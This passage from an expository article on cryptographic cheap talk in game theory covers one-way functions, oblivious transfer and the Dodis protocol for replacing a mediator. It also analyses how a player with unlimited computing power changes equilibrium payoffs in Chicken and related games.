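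One-way functions provide the commitments needed for the coin toss, which let players who take turns imitate simultaneous moves, as in Blum's toss for the car. Suppose player 1 makes the commitment. Player 1 then learns the result first and might refuse to open the commitment after losing. In Chicken, player 2 responds to a refusal by daring, which leaves player 1 with a payoff of at most 1, the same as from accepting the loss. In any other game, a refusal can lead to the Nash equilibrium with the lowest payoff for the player who refused. The lottery chooses only among Nash equilibria, so none of its results can be worse for that player than this punishment.

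One-way functions are therefore enough to achieve every Nash lottery as a computational Nash equilibrium. Gradwohl and colleagues also meet a stricter standard that excludes empty threats, but only for lotteries where no other Nash lottery is better for both players.

In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen ask whether the players need one-way functions for this. They consider bounded players who take turns sending messages, and use the following game.

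| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: D** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both (D,C) and (C,D) are Nash equilibria, and a fair lottery between them gives each player an expected payoff of 2. In every Nash equilibrium, however, at least one player gets 0. If there is any chance that player 2 plays C, player 1 does strictly better with D, and then player 2 gets 0. If player 2 always plays D, player 1 gets 0.

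Unbounded players who take turns sending messages cannot reach (2, 2). Each message can change only the listener's expected payoff, since the speaker's has to stay the same. The listener's expected payoff also stays the same on average over the possible messages, so the average product of the two expected payoffs does not change during the conversation. That product would have to start at 2 × 2 = 4, but it has to end at 0 because every Nash equilibrium gives at least one player a payoff of 0.

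Now suppose some protocol does give bounded players (2, 2). The two payoffs add up to 4 only in (D,C) and (C,D), so the players must end up in each of these half the time. They can turn the protocol into a coin toss by holding the conversation and then calling out a bit instead of playing. Player 1 calls 0 if it would have played D and 1 if it would have played C. Player 2 calls 0 for C and 1 for D. They always call the same bit, and it is fair. Let player 1 win on 0 and player 2 on 1.

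If player 1 had an efficient way of making player 2 call 0 with probability 0.6, it could do so in the game and then play D. Player 2 would play C 60% of the time, and player 1 would average 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 instead of 2, so the protocol would not be an equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so the same goes for player 2. Neither player can win noticeably more than half the time, which is what cryptographers mean by weak coin flipping. It is called weak because a player may still be able to make itself lose. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that weak coin flipping implies one-way functions. So if these players can reach (2, 2), one-way functions exist.

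Tolerating some cheating does not remove the need for one-way functions. *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021) proves that they must exist even if a cheat can win the toss with probability 0.9999. In this game, the result covers protocols in which a cheat could raise its payoff from 2 to 3.9996. Only a toss that one player can rig completely needs no hardness assumption, since that player can toss a coin alone and announce any result.

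Hubáček and colleagues classify payoffs using Impagliazzo's names for possible worlds. In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, and in Cryptomania both exist. A payoff is trivial if some Nash equilibrium gives it, a Minicrypt payoff if only a lottery among Nash equilibria gives it, and a Cryptomania payoff if it lies outside all such lotteries. Some Minicrypt payoffs can be reached without a one-way function, which is consistent with the theorem. For example, an indifferent player can run the lottery, or the players can reach (2, 2) with the XOR toss if they send their messages simultaneously.

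Quantum messages also make the assumption unnecessary. Kerenidis and Zhang use Carlos Mochon's quantum protocol for weak coin flipping, in which even a cheater with unlimited computing power wins with probability at most 1/2 + ε, for any ε > 0 the players choose. They apply it to a couple choosing between Amsterdam and Barcelona. If the two go together, the partner who prefers the chosen city gets 4 and the other gets 2. If they go separately, both get 0. A fair toss gives each an expected payoff of 3, and a cheater can expect at most 3 + 2ε.

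Kerenidis and Zhang say their result covers every correlated equilibrium, but for payoffs beyond the Nash lotteries they add a stage after the game in which each player can reject the other's move, leaving both with 0. In Chicken, this stage alone would let the players agree on (C,C) every time, without a coin, because a player who dared would get 0 instead of 5. Without the added stage, the quantum coin toss gives the players the Nash lotteries. Kerenidis and Zhang also note that oblivious transfer remains impossible against unbounded players even with quantum messages.

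### Why better payoffs need oblivious transfer

For payoffs outside the lotteries, Hubáček and colleagues use another version of Chicken.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 15, 15 | 6, 21 |
| **Player 1: D** | 21, 6 | 0, 0 |

A public coin that chooses between (C,D) and (D,C) gives each player an average of (21 + 6)/2 = 13.5. A mediator who picks (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) with equal probability gives each an average of (15 + 6 + 21)/3 = 14. If computationally bounded players can reach (14, 14) by talking, they can provably also carry out oblivious transfer.

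The payoff determines the probabilities. Let β be the probability of (C,C) and α the probability of (C,D). Since both players get the same, (D,C) must also have probability α. Each player expects

15β + 6α + 21α = 14(2α + β) + (β − α).

The sum 2α + β is a probability, so it is at most 1. The difference β − α cannot be positive, because a player who is about to play C must not gain by daring. This requires 15β + 6α ≥ 21β, which simplifies to α ≥ β. The total can therefore reach 14 only if 2α + β = 1 and β = α, so each of the three pairs has probability 1/3. (In a computational equilibrium all of this holds up to negligible amounts.)

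The conversation must also keep the advice private. A player 1 who is about to play C faces C or D with equal probability. It expects (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5 from obeying and 21/2 = 10.5 from daring, so any useful hint about player 2's action would tip the balance. Suppose that player 1 could run an efficient test on everything it saw, and that the test came out positive with probability x when player 2 had C and with probability y when player 2 had D. If it dared on a positive result, it would gain 6 points against C and lose 6 against D, for an average gain of

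½ · 6x − ½ · 6y = 3(x − y).

With x = 0.51 and y = 0.49, that is 0.06 points. Any noticeable difference between x and y would make cheating profitable, so x and y can't differ noticeably in an equilibrium. If the protocol is an equilibrium, it must therefore be as private as a mediator.

Such private draws are enough for oblivious transfer. One way to build it is as follows.

1. The players hold the conversation twice without playing the game. Each notes the action it would have taken each time.
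2. Player 1 announces whether it had D exactly once. If not, they discard both results and start again.
3. Player 1's secret bit is the answer to the question of which conversation gave it D, the first or the second.
4. Player 2 looks at its own two actions. If it had D in one conversation, player 1 cannot have had D in that one, so player 2 learns the secret bit. If it had C both times, the two conversations look the same to it and it learns nothing.

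In the conversation where player 1 had C, player 2 was equally likely to have C or D. Player 2 therefore receives the bit half the time, and player 1 cannot tell whether it arrived, which is Rabin's original version of oblivious transfer. Each attempt takes two conversations and succeeds if player 1 has D in exactly one of them. This happens with probability 4/9, so the players need 4.5 conversations on average.

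This construction protects the players only if both follow the steps and do no more than analyse what they saw. Cryptographers can use oblivious transfer of this limited kind to build protocols that also withstand cheating. Together with the theorem of Dodis and colleagues, this shows that computationally bounded players can reach the payoffs of every correlated equilibrium if and only if oblivious transfer is possible.

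Hubáček and colleagues contrast games with secure computation between parties who follow the protocol, where every task either implies oblivious transfer or needs no hardness assumption. A coin toss needs none there because one party can toss an honest coin and report the result. Players in a game would lie about the result, so games have an intermediate class of payoffs that need one-way functions but nothing stronger.

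### The conjecture about all the other payoffs

At (14, 14), a player who hears C is indifferent between obeying and daring, so the protocol must not leak anything. Now suppose the players accept a slightly lower payoff by drawing (C,C) with probability 1/5 and each of the other two pairs with probability 2/5. Each then expects 13.8, still more than with the public coin. A player who hears C now thinks that the other has C with probability 1/3, and would dare only if that probability rose above 1/2. The protocol could therefore leak quite a bit of information before the player disobeyed, and the proof for (14, 14) no longer applies.

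Hubáček and colleagues conjecture that every payoff outside the Nash lotteries still needs oblivious transfer. They proved this for protocols that reveal nothing beyond the advice. In that case, the players can use past advice as a noisy channel. Player 1 sends a bit by pointing to an earlier draw in which it had one action for 0 or another for 1, and player 2 looks up its own action in that draw. In Chicken, when player 1 points to a draw in which it had D, player 2 always finds C. When player 1 points to one in which it had C, player 2 finds C or D with equal probability, so the channel garbles only this symbol, half the time. Claude Crépeau, Kirill Morozov and Stefan Wolf had already shown how to carry out oblivious transfer over almost any noisy channel, even between unbounded players.

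The remaining step is to show that advice always has the right kind of noise when its distribution is not a Nash lottery. Each action that player 1 might be advised to play gives it a forecast of player 2's action. Suppose that any two of these forecasts are either identical or have no action in common. The possible pairs of actions then fall into separate groups. Each player can tell the group from its own advice, and within a group the two players' actions are independent. Each group is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the whole distribution is a Nash lottery. So if the distribution is not a Nash lottery, at least two forecasts must overlap without being identical, and the players can use the two actions that produce them to send bits.

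Wang and colleagues found the same dividing line when they asked which pairs of actions two unbounded players can draw privately if they can speak at once. They can do it exactly when

I(X;Y) = C(X;Y).

The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much one player's action reveals about the other's. Wyner's common information C(X;Y) measures how much shared information the players need to generate the pair if they otherwise act independently. For the public coin in Chicken, both are 1 bit. For the good mediator's draw, the mutual information is about 0.25 bits and the common information is larger. The three action pairs in that draw form a single group within which the actions are still correlated, so no fact that both players know accounts for the correlation.

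The conjecture goes beyond the partial result because the messages in a real protocol can leak more than the advice. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether such leaks could make oblivious transfer unnecessary. The more recent protocols by Barakbayeva and colleagues do not settle this question because they rely on a smart contract, whereas the conjecture is about two players on their own.

### An attacker who can break only some codes

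If one-way functions were enough to build oblivious transfer, the distinction between the two classes of payoffs would disappear. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that no construction can build oblivious transfer from a one-way function if it uses the function only as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Most cryptographic constructions work this way.

*Limits of Random Oracles in Secure Computation* (Mahmoody, Maji and Prabhakaran, 2012) extends the result to two-party tasks where the inputs determine the outputs and come from a reasonably small set. When players may cheat, a one-way function used as a black box helps with these tasks only as much as a commitment would. The theorem does not cover a mediator's draw, which is random, and the paper leaves open whether one-way functions could help with random tasks. The older result is enough for (14, 14), because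 players who reached that payoff could also carry out oblivious transfer.

A player may therefore be able to break all public-key encryption and still be unable to invert some one-way functions. Such a player defeats the encrypted version of the mediator, but Nash lotteries are still possible, because the players can toss Blum's coin with a commitment based on a function that the stronger player cannot invert. That function cannot be the multiplication of two large primes, for example, if the stronger player broke the encryption by factoring.

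How much the players lose depends on the game. In the Chicken game with payoffs of 15, 6, 21 and 0, each player's expected payoff falls from 14 to 13.5. The couple choosing between Amsterdam and Barcelona lose nothing, because a fair coin already gives them the highest total the game offers. For the original Chicken game, with payoffs of 4, 1, 5 and 0, the table shows the highest expected payoff each player can get when both get the same amount.

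| What the players can still rely on | Speaking in turn | Speaking at once |
|---|---|---|
| No cryptography | 5/2 | 3 |
| One-way functions but not oblivious transfer | at least 3, less than 10/3 | at least 3, less than 10/3 |
| Oblivious transfer | 10/3 | 10/3 |

If the conjecture is true, both entries in the middle row are exactly 3. One-way functions would then raise each player's payoff by half a point when players have to speak in turn, but would not raise it when they can speak simultaneously.

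## What happens when one player can read the other's encrypted advice?

The theorem of Dodis and colleagues assumes that neither player can break the encryption, so it does not cover a Chooser with unlimited computing power. But their protocol is simple enough that we can work out what such a Chooser would do in Chicken. By reading the Preparer's advice, it raises its expected payoff from 10/3 to 11/3 and lowers the Preparer's to 7/3. If it also uses what it reads to decide which pair to pick, it gets 5 every time and the Preparer gets 1. In both cases the Preparer still does best by following its advice. In some other games the Preparer does better by disobeying, and then the Chooser's power leaves both players worse off.

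### Reading the list

After the first message, the Chooser holds all six entries of the list in encrypted form. An unbounded Chooser can find the Preparer's secret key by trying every possible value and then decrypt the whole list.

In theory, there is a sharp difference between a very powerful player and one with unlimited computing power. Vartiainen studies a team that coordinates by talking in public, in a model that penalizes complex computation. As the penalty for additional complexity shrinks towards zero, perfectly secure communication becomes possible without penalty, but when the penalty is exactly zero, all communication is insecure. The difference matters less in a single game with a fixed key, since a player who can break that key can do everything described below.

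Suppose first that the Chooser follows every step, including the random pick, and only reads. It knows which position it picked, so it knows the Preparer's action before the game starts. A third of the time the Preparer has D. The Chooser's best reply is C, and the payoffs are 5 for the Preparer and 1 for the Chooser. The other two thirds of the time the Preparer has C, and the Chooser dares even if its own advice was to chicken out, so the payoffs are 1 and 5. On average,

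Preparer: 1/3 · 5 + 2/3 · 1 = 7/3,

Chooser: 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 5 = 11/3.

The outcome (C,C) no longer occurs. The players end up in one of the two pure Nash equilibria, and the Chooser's favourite comes up twice as often as the Preparer's. The Chooser's expected payoff rises by 1/3 and the Preparer's falls by 1, so the total drops from 20/3 to 6.

A Preparer that knows all this still has no better option than to obey. If it hears D, the Chooser will chicken out, so daring gives the Preparer 5 instead of 4. If it hears C, the Chooser will dare, so C gives the Preparer 1 and D gives it 0. Breaking off the protocol doesn't help, because the Chooser punishes that by daring too. The Preparer has a stronger reason to obey than it had with the mediator, where a player who heard C expected 5/2 from either action.

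### Picking the pair

An unbounded Chooser can select the advice as well as read it. Once it has decrypted the list, it can pick the position of the pair (C,D) instead of a random one. The Preparer decrypts what comes back, finds C and plays it. The Chooser dares and gets 5. It could also pick the position of (C,C) and dare anyway, since the Preparer receives C in both cases.

The protocol does not detect this. The Chooser has to prove that its ciphertext is a refreshed copy of an entry from the first column, which it is. No step checks that the Chooser picked at random, because a Chooser that cannot read the list gains nothing by favoring one position.

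The proof does restrict the Chooser to actions on the list. Each ciphertext decrypts to only one message, so even with unlimited computing power the Chooser can't pass off an action that isn't there, except with a tiny probability. If an action would be ruinous for the Preparer and the mediator never recommends it, the Chooser can't recommend it either. This doesn't protect the Preparer in Chicken, because the action that the Chooser wants to recommend is on the list twice.

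Letting a public coin decide the position would not repair the protocol. The Preparer made the shuffled list and knows what is at every position, so it would then learn the Chooser's advice.

| The Chooser | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | Preparer gets | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows the protocol and obeys | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| reads the Preparer's advice | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 | 11/3 |
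| reads the list and picks the pair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The Preparer learns almost nothing about cheating from a single game, because it receives C two times in three with an honest Chooser as well. Repeated games between the same two players give it more evidence. If the Chooser is honest, the probability that the Preparer receives C twelve times in a row is only (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A Chooser that only reads the advice produces a different pattern, since it dares every time the Preparer has C, while an honest one would dare half the time. The probability that an honest Chooser would dare in seven such games in a row is 1 in 128. A careful Chooser could cheat only occasionally, but it would gain less.

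### How much risk the Preparer should accept

Usually the Preparer will not know whether the Chooser can break its code. Let p be the probability that it can, and suppose that an unbounded Chooser always picks its favourite pair. By agreeing to the protocol, the Preparer then expects

(1 − p) · 10/3 + p · 1 = 10/3 − 7p/3.

If the two players have a coin that neither can rig, they can toss it to choose between (C,D) and (D,C), which gives the Preparer an expected payoff of 3. The protocol is at least as good for the Preparer only if 7p/3 ≤ 1/3, or p ≤ 1/7. Without such a coin, the Preparer might compare the protocol with the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives 5/2 and requires no communication. The protocol is then at least as good if 7p/3 ≤ 5/6, or p ≤ 5/14.

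Each threshold is the payoff the protocol adds divided by the payoff the attack removes, so both can be much lower in games where the mediator adds little. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 15, 6, 21 and 0, the protocol gives each player 14 and the fair lottery gives 13.5, while a Chooser that picks its favourite pair leaves the Preparer with 6. The protocol adds 0.5 and the attack removes 8, so the Preparer should agree only if p is at most 1/16. The Preparer can accept a higher p if the Chooser only reads the advice. In the original game, the Preparer's expected payoff is then 10/3 − p, which beats the fair lottery up to p = 1/3 and the mixed equilibrium up to p = 5/6.

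The analysis so far concerns what the Preparer should agree to before the protocol runs. Once it has run, the Preparer does best to obey its advice, whatever the value of p. When the Preparer hears C, the possibility that the Chooser picked the pair makes the Chooser more likely to dare. The probability is (1 + 2p)/(2 + p), which rises from 1/2 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. The more likely the Chooser is to dare, the stronger the Preparer's reason to chicken out, as advised.

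The Preparer also learns nothing from the Chooser's eagerness to run the protocol, because both types of Chooser prefer it to the fair lottery. The lottery gives either type 3, while the protocol gives an unbounded Chooser 5 and a bounded Chooser 10/3. If the Preparer thinks the probability p that the Chooser is unbounded is above 1/7 and therefore insists on the lottery, a bounded Chooser loses 1/3 of a point. It's hard to see how a bounded Chooser could prove that it can't break the encryption.

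### A game in which the advice becomes useless

In Chicken, the Preparer still obeys its advice because each of its two actions is part of a pure Nash equilibrium. If the Chooser reads the recommended action and plays a best response to it, the Preparer gains nothing by switching. A game with no pure Nash equilibrium lacks this property. Hubáček and colleagues construct a family of such games, though their purpose is to study which punishments are credible. Filling in the smallest of these games with the payoffs −10, 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the following game.

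| | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ | Player 2: b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a₁** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | −10, −10 |
| **Player 1: a₂** | −10, −10 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: a₃** | 3, 0 | −10, −10 | 0, 1 |

The best replies form a cycle. If player 1 plays a₁, player 2's best reply is b₁. Player 1's best reply to b₁ is a₃, and player 2's best reply to a₃ is b₃. Player 1's best reply to b₃ is a₂, player 2's best reply to a₂ is b₂, and player 1's best reply to b₂ is a₁.

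A mediator can keep the players away from the three disastrous outcomes altogether. The correlated equilibrium given by Hubáček and colleagues draws (a₁,b₁), (a₁,b₂) and (a₂,b₂) with probability 11/36 each, and (a₂,b₃), (a₃,b₁) and (a₃,b₃) with probability 1/36 each. Player 1 expects

11/36 · (2 + 3 + 2) + 1/36 · (1 + 3 + 0) = 81/36 = 2.25,

and the same sum for player 2 comes to 91/36, or about 2.53. To do without the mediator, the players can run the protocol with a list of 36 pairs, on which each of the likelier pairs appears eleven times.

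Suppose player 1 is the Preparer and player 2 is a Chooser that both players know has unlimited computing power. If the Preparer obeyed its advice, the Chooser would answer a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂, and a₃ with b₃. But a Preparer that foresees this would want to disobey whatever advice it receives. If told to play a₁, it would switch to a₃, and if told to play a₂, it would switch to a₁, in both cases getting 3 instead of 2. If told to play a₃, it would switch to a₂ and get 1 instead of 0. The Chooser can foresee these switches too and would change its replies, so the players' reasoning goes in a circle.

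Play can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Both players know the Preparer's advice. The Chooser also knows its own advice, but this doesn't help it predict the Preparer's action any better, because the Preparer has never seen it. Given the Preparer's advice, the two actions are therefore independent, and each has to be a best reply to the other. This game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each player plays its three actions with probabilities 133/421, 131/421 and 157/421. The players then reach a disastrous outcome about a third of the time, and each gets an average payoff of −911/421, or about −2.16.

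So the Chooser's computing power makes the advice worthless to both players. Compared with using the mediator, the Preparer loses about 4.41 points and the Chooser, the stronger player, loses slightly more, about 4.69.

Being able to read the encrypted advice helps the Chooser if the Preparer doesn't know about it. The Chooser can pick a position at which the Preparer has a₁, play b₁ and get 3, the highest payoff in the game, while the Preparer gets 2. The Chooser therefore can't make the arrangement work again by promising not to read the advice, because the Chooser would gain by breaking the promise if the Preparer believed it.

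The advice doesn't lose its value at the first suspicion. Suppose again that the Chooser is unbounded with probability p, and that it then always picks a pair with a₁ and plays b₁. A Preparer that hears a₁ could switch to a₃, which would gain it 1 point against b₁ and cost it 13 against b₂. It therefore obeys until it is more than 13/14 sure of facing b₁. Before the game, (a₁,b₁) and (a₁,b₂) are equally likely if the Chooser is honest, so by Bayes' rule

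P(b₁ | a₁) = (11 + 25p)/(22 + 14p).

This reaches 13/14 at p = 11/14 (about 79%). Up to that point the Preparer obeys, and its expected payoff never falls below 2.05.

A Chooser that reads the advice but picks at random gives the Preparer more reason to disobey. With the original 36 pairs, a player 1 who hears a₂ expects 23/12 from either a₂ or a₁, so any chance that the Chooser has read the advice and will answer with b₂ makes a₁ the better choice. The players can partly protect against this by putting (a₂,b₃) on the list twice. This lowers player 1's payoff by about 0.03 points and player 2's by about 0.01, but the Preparer then keeps following the advice up to a probability p = 11/24, or about 46%, that the Chooser has read it.

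### When it pays not to know

A player who can break codes receives the same messages as one who cannot, but can do more with them. Gossner (2010) proved in *Ability and knowledge* that this extra ability can formally be treated as extra information. If some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the two games can be described so that those players have more information in the first. Results about the value of information therefore also apply to computing power.

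Extra information never hurts a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows by examples that in games, extra information for one player can help everyone, help only that player, help only the other player, or harm both. Zero-sum games are the only class without these anomalies, and only under certain conditions. Only the better informed player gains in Chicken with an unbounded Chooser, while both players lose in the game with the circle of best replies.

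Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to this comparison between a game in which everyone knows that a player is informed and one in which everyone knows that it isn't. Neyman argues that both situations have to be parts of one larger game of incomplete information, and proves that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium in the larger game. The examples with a probability p are consistent with this result. As long as the Preparer is unsure and obeys, the unbounded Chooser gets 3 and the bounded one 2.53. The Chooser's loss of 4.69 points comes from the Preparer knowing about its power. That loss still matters to two players deciding whether to run the protocol, and a Chooser with a reputation for breaking codes can't avoid it by choosing to be ignorant this once.

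### Committing before the advice arrives

Both players in the 3×3 game would do better if the Preparer could commit to following its advice before hearing it. The Preparer would then expect about 1.89 and the Chooser about 2.89, instead of −2.16 each, even if the Chooser reads everything. Game theorists define a weaker kind of equilibrium for players who can commit in this way.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial introduced in 1978, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known distribution, but each player must decide in advance whether to follow the advice. A player that declines never sees its advice and has to choose an action of its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by declining while the other player commits. For player 1 this means that, for every action a′,

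Σ p(a, b) u₁(a, b) ≥ Σ p(a, b) u₁(a′, b),

where both sums now run over all pairs (a, b). In an ordinary correlated equilibrium the inequality has to hold separately for each piece of advice that player 1 might hear. Here it has to hold only on average, so disappointing advice can be balanced by good advice that the player might have received instead.

In Chicken, the average test and the separate test are equivalent, because a player who declines the advice and always dares departs from it only when it would have been C. The same argument holds whenever each player has just two actions.

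When players have three actions, it can matter that one of them can read the other's encrypted advice. *Coarse Correlation and Coordination in a Game* (Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2017) reports an experiment on a game whose only Nash equilibrium is also its only correlated equilibrium, but in which an equal lottery over three outcomes gives players who commit to it a higher payoff than the equilibrium. The following game has the same features.

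| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

Top is better than Bottom for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and Left is better than Centre for player 2. Once Bottom and Centre are eliminated, Top is also better than Middle, and Left is the best reply to Top. Rational players who are free to disobey a mediator will therefore play (Top, Left), which gives them 3 each. Suppose instead that they commit to an equal lottery over (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). Each expects (3 + 5 + 2)/3 = 10/3. If player 1 declines, the best option is to play Top every time, which gives (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3. Player 2 gets the same from always playing Left, so both prefer to commit. If player 1 were told to play Bottom but were still free to choose, player 1 would switch to Top and get 4 instead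 of 2.

Such gains also occur in economic models. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* identifies a class of games, including a duopoly in which two firms decide how much to produce, where coarse correlated equilibria can give higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium, but ordinary correlated equilibria can't.

Holding players to such a commitment normally requires a binding contract. In *Cryptographically Blinded Games*, Hubáček and Park replace the contract with encryption. The players first run a secure computation that draws the pair of actions and gives them to the players in encrypted form. They then play a "blinded" version of the game, in which the moves are encryptions of the original actions. A player submits its ciphertext without knowing which action it contains, so it can't back out because it dislikes the advice. Hubáček and Park prove that every computational coarse correlated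 equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the extended game with the same payoffs, and vice versa. They still need a very weak mediator, whose actions anyone can verify and whose output doesn't affect the players' choices.

The construction for two players requires that neither can decrypt its own move. If player 1 has unlimited computing power in the game above, it decrypts its move and, whenever the move is Bottom, submits an encryption of Top instead. Player 1 then averages (3 + 5 + 4)/3 = 4, and player 2 averages (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. If player 2 expects this, it will play Left instead of committing, and player 1's best reply is Top. Both then get 3, a third of a point less than if player 1 could not read its own move.

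## Can the roles be arranged so that the stronger player's power does no harm?

If the players know that one of them cannot break the encryption, they can make unequal computing power harmless by making that player the Chooser and the other the Preparer. In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, encryption protects only the Preparer's advice. The Chooser's advice stays secret even from a Preparer with unlimited computing power, so in Chicken both players again expect 10/3. However, a strong player would rather be the Chooser and can pretend to be weak to get that role.

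### What an unbounded Preparer can find out

Dodis and colleagues observe that the Chooser's security does not depend on the encryption hiding anything. They use this to simplify the protocol and do not discuss players of unequal power. An unbounded Preparer might still do harm in other ways, for example by getting the Chooser to accept a false list, so every safeguard the Chooser relies on is worth checking.

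The Chooser's main secret is the position it picked. In the small ElGamal example with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 9, where the number 3 stands for C, suppose the Preparer has encrypted C as (2, 4) at position 1 and as (18, 9) at position 3. The Chooser sends back (3, 16), which decrypts to C. It could have made this pair by refreshing position 1 with r′ = 7 or position 3 with r′ = 2. The Chooser draws r′ at random from eleven values, so the two explanations are equally likely. More computing power would not help the Preparer, because it already has the secret key and can work out both explanations.

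This works only with a properly made key. The Chooser should check p, q and g, and also that h is a square modulo p, which holds if h^q equals 1 modulo p. If h is not a square, the second number in the refreshed pair is a square exactly when r + r′ is even. An unbounded Preparer can compute the remainder of r + r′ modulo q from the first number. Because q is odd, this remainder and the parity of r + r′ together show whether r + r′ is at least q. If the Preparer had used a small r at position 1 and an r close to q at position 3, it would nearly always know which of the two the Chooser had picked.

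The next safeguard is the Preparer's proof that its list is correct. A false list passes each round with probability at most 1/2, however powerful the Preparer is, because each ciphertext decrypts to only one message. But the players run all the rounds at once, and the Chooser commits to its coin tosses before it sees the shuffled lists. If the Preparer could read the tosses in that commitment, it could prepare shuffled lists that let a false list pass every round. It could then encrypt a different number at each position, learn which position the Chooser picked, and raise its expected payoff to 11/3.

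Dodis and colleagues prevent this with a commitment that hides the tosses unconditionally. One such scheme works in the same group as ElGamal. The Preparer picks a secret number z and sends y = gᶻ. To commit to a number b, which encodes its tosses, the Chooser picks a random a and sends

gᵃ · yᵇ.

For every possible b, exactly one a gives the same commitment, so the commitment contains no information about b. A Chooser that knew z could open the commitment as any other number b′ by claiming to have used a + z(b − b′) instead of a, but a bounded Chooser cannot compute z.

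The Chooser must also prove that its ciphertext came from the list, without revealing the position. In each round it reveals either a fresh random shuffle of the first column or the place in the shuffled column that matches its ciphertext. The shuffle does not depend on its pick, and the matching place is equally likely to be any of those that hold the same action, so even a Preparer that decrypts everything learns only that action.

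Finally, the Preparer opens the second column. With ElGamal, the first number in a ciphertext fixes the random exponent, and the exponent and the second number together fix the message, so the Preparer cannot open a D as a C. With Goldwasser–Micali encryption, a dishonest Preparer could choose a key that makes encryptions of 0 and 1 interchangeable, so it must first prove that its key does not do this.

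| Safeguard | Protects | Works against an unbounded opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the list | Preparer | No |
| Proof that the list is correct | Chooser | Yes, except with probability 2⁻ᵏ |
| Refreshing the ciphertext | Chooser | Yes |
| Secrecy of the Chooser's proof | Chooser | Yes |
| Proof that the ciphertext came from the list | Preparer | Yes, except with probability 2⁻ᵏ |
| Opening of the second column | Chooser | Yes |

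Dodis and colleagues suggest that in some games the players' incentives might make some of the proofs unnecessary. In Chicken, the incentives at least make the proofs much shorter. A Preparer with a false list would pass a single round half the time and then average 11/3. Otherwise it would be punished and get at most 1, so its overall average would be at most 7/3. A Chooser that forged an encryption of C would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Both would get 10/3 by being honest, so one round of each proof is enough, provided that each player would carry out the punishment. With only one round, the Chooser also doesn't need to commit to its coin toss.

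### The equilibrium with a strong Preparer

Dodis and colleagues do not state a theorem about an unbounded Preparer and a bounded Chooser, but one follows from their protocol. Whatever the Preparer does, a list that passes the Chooser's check is correct except with negligible probability, the Chooser picks a random position, and the Preparer learns only its own action. It can then continue, so that the Chooser learns the matching action, or stop and face the minmax punishment. It would have the same options with a mediator that advised it first, and there it does best to continue and obey. Write σ_P and σ_C for the strategies of running the protocol honestly and then obeying. Then

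u_P(σ_P′, σ_C) ≤ u_P(σ_P, σ_C) + negl(k) for every strategy σ_P′, however much computation it takes,

u_C(σ_P, σ_C′) ≤ u_C(σ_P, σ_C) + negl(k) for every efficient strategy σ_C′.

The second condition comes from the original theorem. It still holds because an honest Preparer runs an efficient program and does not use its extra power. Every correlated equilibrium payoff can therefore still be achieved.

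*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) describes two general results about replacing a mediator with a protocol. Following the protocol is an approximate Nash equilibrium if it is statistically secure, and an approximate equilibrium among computationally bounded players if it is only computationally secure. An equilibrium requires only that neither player gains by deviating alone, so a protocol can be statistically secure against the unbounded player and only computationally secure against the bounded one.

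This doesn't contradict the proof that two unbounded players can reach only Nash lotteries by talking. That proof applies only if both players can choose a best reply to everything the messages reveal, and here only the Preparer can, because the other player can't fully read the messages.

Changing the players' roles can prevent the harm. In the 3×3 game with the cycle of best replies, a Chooser known to be unbounded made the advice useless, and each player's payoff fell by more than 4 points. If the unbounded player prepares the list instead, both players get their full payoffs of 2.25 and 2.53 again.

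### Protocols against an all-powerful player

Cryptographers have studied players of unequal power since the 1980s. In *Fair Games Against an All-Powerful Adversary*, Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung (1993) consider a weak device interacting with an infinitely powerful one that it does not trust. The strong device can hide its information by encrypting it, but the weak device must hide its own so well that no computation could recover it. They show that the two can still run any secure protocol of reasonable length, using any one-way function.

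This does not contradict Impagliazzo and Rudich's result that players cannot build oblivious transfer from a one-way function used only as a black box. Their result concerns bounded players, whereas an unbounded player can invert the function. Suppose that f is a one-way function that permutes the strings of some fixed length, and that the weak player wants one of two bits held by the strong player. The weak player can get it as follows, provided both players follow the steps.

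1. The weak player picks a random string x and computes f(x). It also picks a second string at random, without knowing which input f would turn into it.
2. It sends both strings, putting f(x) first if it wants the first bit and second if it wants the second bit. Both strings are uniformly random, so the strong player cannot tell which bit the weak player wants.
3. The strong player inverts f on both strings. From each input it derives one bit that is hard to predict from the output, and uses it to mask one of its own bits. It then sends both masked bits.
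4. The weak player knows x, so it can unmask the bit it wanted. It cannot unmask the other one.

A dishonest weak player could compute both strings from inputs it knows and read both bits, so a complete protocol needs a further check. Two bounded players cannot use this method because neither can carry out step 3. They need a function with a trapdoor that lets its owner invert it.

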